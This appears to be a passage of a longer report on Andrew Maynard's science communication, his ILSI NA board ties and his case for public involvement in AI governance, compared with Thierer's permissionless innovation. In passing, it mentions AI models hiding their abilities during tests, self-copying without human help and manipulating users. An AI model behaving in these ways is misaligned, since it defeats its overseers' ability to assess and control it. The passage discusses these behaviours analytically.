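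Explaining science can still improve engagement. Suppose the village is about to vote on the weedkiller. A villager who has watched a short video on hazard and exposure could ask the toxicologist how anyone measured the farmworkers' intake, and whether it would be higher on a windy day. These are better questions than whether the product is "toxic", and the answers might change some votes.

But the video would help only the villagers who saw it. A weeder who is not a casual learner and has never thought of searching for "hazard and risk" will not find it on their own. Someone would have to show it at the meeting or explain the same things in person.

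### Industry ties

Maynard hopes that videos by academics will be a trustworthy alternative to the misleading ones on YouTube. Viewers therefore have a reason to care who makes the videos. Maynard says more than a fifth of Risk Bites videos involved collaboration. For example, *What Does "Probably Causes Cancer" Mean?* was a joint project with Grist.

The collaboration that raises the most questions is a video on Tox21, a US government programme to find faster ways to test chemicals for harmful effects. The International Life Sciences Institute North America (ILSI NA), a non-profit with funding from food companies, asked Maynard to make it. He was a trustee of ILSI NA from 2012 to 2021 and vice-chair of its board for the last two of those years, then served on its successor's board until 2024.

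GMWatch's *Researchers find International Life Sciences Institute "acts to promote the corporate agenda of its funders"* reports that ILSI NA's draft 2016 tax return showed $317,827 from PepsiCo and more than $200,000 each from Mars, Coca-Cola and Mondelez. GMWatch campaigns against genetically modified food, and its article summarises a study whose authors wanted people to treat ILSI as part of the private sector rather than as an independent scientific body. *Partnership for an unhealthy planet* (2020), by the campaign group Corporate Accountability, cites research showing that close to 40% of ILSI NA's publications from 2013 to 2017 had no disclosure statement, despite ILSI's support or funding. Maynard was on the board throughout that period. The parent organisation, ILSI (2019), says that it does not lobby and that it forbids its branches to promote their member companies' commercial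 interests.

In the 2021 paper, Maynard names ILSI NA as the source of the request and says he is "affiliated" with it. He is right to disclose the connection there, but "affiliated" is a vague description of a vice-chair of the board. The formal statement at the end declares no commercial or financial relationships that could look like a conflict of interest. Maynard doesn't say in the paper whether anyone paid for the video.

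The other partners make a one-sided video less likely. Maynard worked on it with people from the EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls on chemicals. A script that played down chemical risks would have had to satisfy both groups, assuming they had a chance to object. But they joined a project whose subject ILSI NA had proposed. Maynard argues that whoever defines a risk can keep other concerns off the agenda, and whoever requests a video has a little of the same power.

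The board seat matters more for Maynard's articles about food. While he was a trustee, he wrote *No, Metal Oxides in your food Won't Kill You* (2014) for The Conversation. The following year, he wrote another article there asking whether titanium dioxide, a whitener that Dunkin' Donuts had decided to stop using, was harmful. Maynard's CV also lists a 2014–2017 subcontract from Michigan State University, worth $370,149, for risk communication at a centre on ingredient safety.

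None of this shows that anyone influenced what he wrote. Maynard had studied the toxicity of tiny particles for years, and a toxicologist with no industry ties might have reached the same conclusions. But most readers can't check the toxicology, so they have to decide how far to trust the author. The Conversation asks authors to declare relevant interests alongside their articles, and a seat on the board of a group that food companies fund is clearly relevant to an article about whether food is safe.

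## Maynard's case for public involvement in AI

Maynard has argued since at least 2017 that the people who build AI should not decide its future alone. His view of the technology itself has changed more. In 2017 he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, was a distraction. By 2025 he was publishing material that treated it seriously and raised doubts about whether responsible innovation could keep up.

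### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, California, which produced 23 principles on matters such as safety, human values and shared prosperity. Stilgoe and Maynard responded in the Guardian with *It's time for some messy, democratic discussions about the future of AI* (2017). They approved of the principles' aims but called them "rather Motherhood and Apple Pie", meaning that hardly anyone could disagree with them. They also complained that the principles left out the public.

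If a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot and cuts its prices, it could call this shared prosperity because every customer pays less, while the staff could say the opposite. The principle gives no way to choose between these views, and a meeting of AI experts is unlikely to include anyone from the call centre.

Scientists also met at Asilomar in 1975 to agree on guidelines for early genetic engineering, after pausing some of their research the year before. People often describe that meeting as a model of responsible innovation, but Stilgoe later pointed out in *Summit and new UKRI programme can drive a democratic approach to regulation* that the researchers who would have to follow the guidelines also set the agenda.

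The organisers of the 2017 conference did at least listen to their critics. That November, the Future of Life Institute invited Stilgoe and Maynard onto its podcast, where one topic was how the public could have a say.

### Superintelligence and what people worry about

In the Guardian article, Stilgoe and Maynard described superintelligence as a distraction with "rather long odds". They guessed that citizens would care more about their livelihoods than about AI ending the world.

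An unlikely danger can still be important. Few houses burn down, but most owners insure theirs. On Maynard's definition of risk, a technology that could kill everyone threatens everything that anyone values, so even a small chance of that matters a great deal. Miles Brundage, then at the ASU science policy centre where Maynard had given his seminar on risk innovation, had already written a favourable review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), listed "responsible innovation" among its keywords, so people in Maynard's field could see responsible innovation as compatible with concern about superintelligence.

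The claim about citizens was itself a guess at public opinion, and Maynard criticises developers for making such guesses. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi report three online experiments with 10,800 people. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, as a source of immediate harm or as beneficial. They were much more concerned about immediate harms, such as bias and job losses, than about human extinction. This partly supports the guess about citizens' priorities, although immediate harms include more than threats to livelihoods.

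Hoes and Gilardi also tested whether headlines about catastrophe distract people from immediate harms. The headlines made people worry more about catastrophe, but no less about immediate harms. Politicians and research funders might still be distracted, since they have limited time and money, but the experiments didn't test that.

Polls have found that many Americans worry that AI could threaten humanity. People can have this fear even if they are more concerned about jobs. If the public should help set the agenda for AI, as Stilgoe and Maynard argued, that agenda should include human survival.

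### AI compared with nanotechnology

In a 2023 article for The Conversation, Maynard and Dudley called AI development "much more exclusionary" than nanotechnology had been. The White House was mainly consulting the chief executives of AI companies, and Senate hearings favoured technical experts. Maynard and Dudley saw close parallels between the two technologies, since both raised fears about jobs and even human extinction. They wanted AI developers to engage early with people who don't know the technical details, and warned that time to do so was running out.

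The US government paid for much of the early nanotechnology research, so it could support public consultation as part of the same programme. But private companies pay for most of the development of the largest AI models, so a government that wants these companies to consult the public has to persuade them or pass a law.

Most people never noticed nanotechnology, whereas many now use AI at work or see their children use it for homework. AI companies therefore can't count on the public indifference that may have protected makers of nanomaterials. This strengthens the business case for engaging the public, but it also means that consultations like those on nanotechnology would probably not keep people as calm about AI.

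### When consequences arrive before remedies

By December 2023, Maynard was worried about the speed of technological change. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a seminar in Washington that month, he asked what happens when a technology's consequences emerge faster than people can innovate their way out of them. Societies have coped with disruptive technologies for thousands of years, he said, but they usually had time to respond.

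Suppose a new AI model lets fraudsters imitate anyone's voice, and banks need a year to change how they identify customers by phone. If a better model defeats the new checks within six months, the banks never catch up, even though they respond sensibly each time.

According to ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement*, Maynard proposed "agile regulation", which would keep pace with an industry and learn from it as the technology changes. He also wanted to apply his idea of orphan risks to AI, and complained that computer scientists had played too large a part in developing the technology without understanding its social consequences.

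He distinguished responsible innovation from "responsible AI", the term that policymakers had begun to use. A company might meet a typical responsible AI standard by checking that its call-centre chatbot is secure and treats customers fairly. Responsible innovation would also require the company to listen to its staff and be willing to change its plan.

However, Maynard told the audience that "we cannot stop the emergence of transformative AI", only steer it. That rules out one of the main choices the public might want to make. The prediction is also too strong, because training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments can monitor and restrict. Stopping AI everywhere would be extremely difficult, but a government could delay or prohibit some kinds.

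In April 2025, the ASU Future of Being Human initiative published a longer treatment of the problem, *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development*. It responds to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors in which AI systems improve themselves and may reach superintelligence before the end of the decade. OpenAI's Deep Research tool wrote the report, and Maynard reviewed and edited it. The wording is therefore weak evidence of exactly what he thinks, but he was willing to publish the conclusions under his initiative's name.

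Those conclusions are awkward for his position because responsible innovation relies on time to think, openness and discussion. In the scenario, AI makes major advances every month, companies and governments keep them secret, and countries race for strategic advantage. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative calls responsible innovation "structurally outmatched" under these conditions, but "insufficient alone" rather than obsolete. It sees signs that this is already happening, citing companies that cut their ethics teams and a 2023 letter, which developers largely ignored, in which more than 1,000 people called for a pause in training the largest models.

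The report proposes an international inspection agency, licences for the largest training runs, automatic shutdown systems and, among its "more radical ideas", emergency bans on some kinds of AI development. This is a considerable change from saying that AI can only be steered. The report still proposes broader public involvement, but mainly to put pressure on governments and companies. It calls for communities around the world to help create the new institutions but doesn't explain how they could do so in time.

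Maynard also takes rapid change seriously in his own writing from the same month. *The future of being human* (2025), an essay for the Yidan Prize, an education award, discusses the prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that biology and medicine could make a century's progress in ten years. None of this retracts the 2017 article, but Maynard would have had little reason to commission a report on whether responsible innovation could survive the approach of superintelligence if he still expected superintelligence to remain a long shot.

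### The newsletter and the 2025 book

Maynard publishes most of his current thinking in a newsletter, *The Future of Being Human*. He wants it to help create spaces where people can discuss the future "no matter who we are or where we come from". He also embraces the "messiness" that he and Stilgoe called for in 2017.

Several essays from 2025 are about what AI systems might do to people or for them. One discusses a new framework for governing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Another uses the idea of "motive, means, and opportunity" from detective work to examine how advanced AI could manipulate people. With a shopping assistant, for example, one could ask whether its owner profits from steering customers, whether it knows enough about them to steer them, and how often they rely on it.

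Manipulation is a particular problem for public engagement. If villagers ask a chatbot about a new weedkiller before they vote on it, the chatbot's answers may influence what they say they want. The organisers could still treat the vote as the villagers' own view. Letting the villagers question experts who disagree with one another might help, but they would still bring opinions that AI had helped to form.

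In October 2025, Maynard and the venture capitalist Jeffrey Abbott published *AI and the Art of Being Human*, a practical guide for people who want to live well with AI. In an essay on a similar theme published that August, Maynard asked what happens when AI begins to influence "who we are and how we behave". This theme follows naturally from a definition of risk that includes threats to identity.

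A guide like this can help people decide how to use AI, but it gives them little control over how others use it. A call-centre worker might read the book and think carefully about what makes her work meaningful, and her employer could still replace her with a chatbot.

Maynard's Future of Being Human initiative at ASU has also turned towards people who have power or soon will. *Explore our work with AI* describes the initiative's next phase, which concerns how leaders are "formed and equipped" for an age of AI. The initiative counts "private conversations that shift decisions" among its most important results, and says these are hard to measure. Good advice to a chief executive may help call-centre workers more than a public meeting that the company ignores. But the decision stays with the chief executive, and outsiders can't check what the conversation achieved.

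### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, offers the most direct alternative to Maynard's approach. He defends "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to develop new things without asking for approval first. In the R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer's Fight for Technological Freedom*, he contrasts this with a "mother, may I" approach, in which innovators have to wait for permission.

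The dispute is partly about who bears the burden of proof. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), Thierer compares the choice of default to red and green traffic lights. Under a red light, developers must show that a product is acceptable before releasing it, while under a green light they can release it unless someone shows it would cause serious harm. Thierer accepts that many policies fall between the two. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, he and his co-authors recommended the green light for AI while it was at an early stage, along with "prudence, patience".

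This is a serious argument, because the harm caused by delay is easy to overlook. If regulators spend two years consulting people about an AI tool that detects cancer, some patients the tool would have saved may die. Those patients probably won't attend the consultation, since they don't yet know they are ill. Maynard can hardly dismiss this, because he has argued that failing to develop a technology can itself be a risk.

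In his early 2025 essay *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, Maynard attacked the idea of permissionless innovation and asked what could go wrong as people remove "the guardrails of responsibility" from AI. The essay is tagged with the name of Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Hoffman had just published an optimistic book about AI and, in an interview with Fortune (2025), agreed that the US government should ease its regulation of technology.

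Thierer's approach works best when harm is visible and people can repair it. If a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, the company can pay the difference and correct the fault. The approach works less well when harm is irreversible or spreads before anyone can prove it. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises Thierer's view as letting experiments proceed unless there is a "concrete, near-term threat", and using specific laws to deal with abuses. The voice-imitating fraudsters could be using a model several versions newer by the time such a law took effect.

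Maynard and Thierer could still agree about many products. A company can consult its customers and staff without anyone's permission, and under Thierer's principle the government has no reason to object. Their disagreement begins when people consider a product unacceptable and the developer wants to release it anyway. Only Stilgoe's democratic argument clearly supports a public right to refuse such a product.

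### Specialists and slow deliberation

Test results don't settle how much danger from AI is acceptable, so the public can still discuss AI safety despite the objection that it is too technical. The objection is a good reason to leave the testing to specialists, because ordinary people can't tell whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, and a confident but mistaken public could demand useless precautions.

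Some AI companies, for example, have policies for pausing development if a model comes close to being able to build weapons or copy itself without human help. Specialists have to judge whether a model has reached that point, but machine learning experts have no special authority to decide how much risk a company may impose on everyone else. A public panel can decide that a one in a thousand chance of disaster is too high, but it should rely on technical evidence for the size of that chance.

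The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a consultation on one model may be out of date before it ends. But some questions change much more slowly than the models, such as whether an AI system should be allowed to fire a worker, or who should be able to halt a dangerous training run. People could discuss these in advance, and officials could apply the answers to each new model. This would not help much with an unforeseen danger, where officials would have to decide quickly and consult people afterwards.

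### Two public deliberations

Two exercises from 2023 give some idea of what is possible. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, in which about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project write rules for how a chatbot should behave. Participants proposed rules and cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements through Polis, the software used in the vTaiwan consultation on Uber.

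The researchers combined the statements that had broad support and trained a small model on them. About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, but the public put more weight on impartiality and on making the chatbot accessible to people with disabilities. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's rules and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Based on this work, Anthropic added a principle about respect for disability rights to the rules for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

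The effect on the product was real but small. Participants mostly voted on short statements and did not discuss them at length. Anthropic also chose the question, so people could influence how a chatbot behaved but not whether the company should build a more powerful one.

The second exercise, the People's Panel on AI, involved much more discussion. Connected by Data, a British non-profit, organised it around the UK government's international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Eleven members of the public, chosen by lottery, spent several days at public events in London. They questioned experts and then wrote recommendations, including a global body for governing AI, a role for citizens in decisions, and support for workers as AI changed their jobs.

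The panel shows that people can learn about AI and develop considered proposals within about a week, so deliberation needn't always be slow. But eleven people can't represent a country very precisely. They also had no place at the summit, and the governments there didn't have to respond. Anthropic's exercise involved less discussion but had more effect, because the organisation that asked the question could change the product, much as in the successful cases that d'Angelo and colleagues reviewed.

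### Who gets consulted now

The 2023 complaint that AI policy relied on company executives and technical experts needs some qualification. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) describes how President Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to prepare the plan. The government invited comments from anyone, a much more open process than meeting with chief executives, and received more than 10,000.

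But an invitation to comment is only a small step towards public engagement. A large company can pay lawyers to write a detailed submission, while a call-centre worker may never hear that the government has asked for comments. Neither is guaranteed a reply. When the plan came out in July, Maynard wrote that it put "speed, power, and US AI supremacy" ahead of almost everything else, though he expected it to do some good.

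In *Responsible AI* (2025), Philip Inglesant of the campaign group Scientists for Global Responsibility warned that the AI boom could run "like a steamroller over responsible innovation". He criticised the British government's AI plan for pushing social concerns aside in its effort to make the country an "AI maker".

The complaint probably still holds in late 2026, at least in the US, although the clearest evidence is from 2025. More people can now send their views to the government, but it has no regular process in which members of the public discuss AI with experts and make recommendations that officials must answer.
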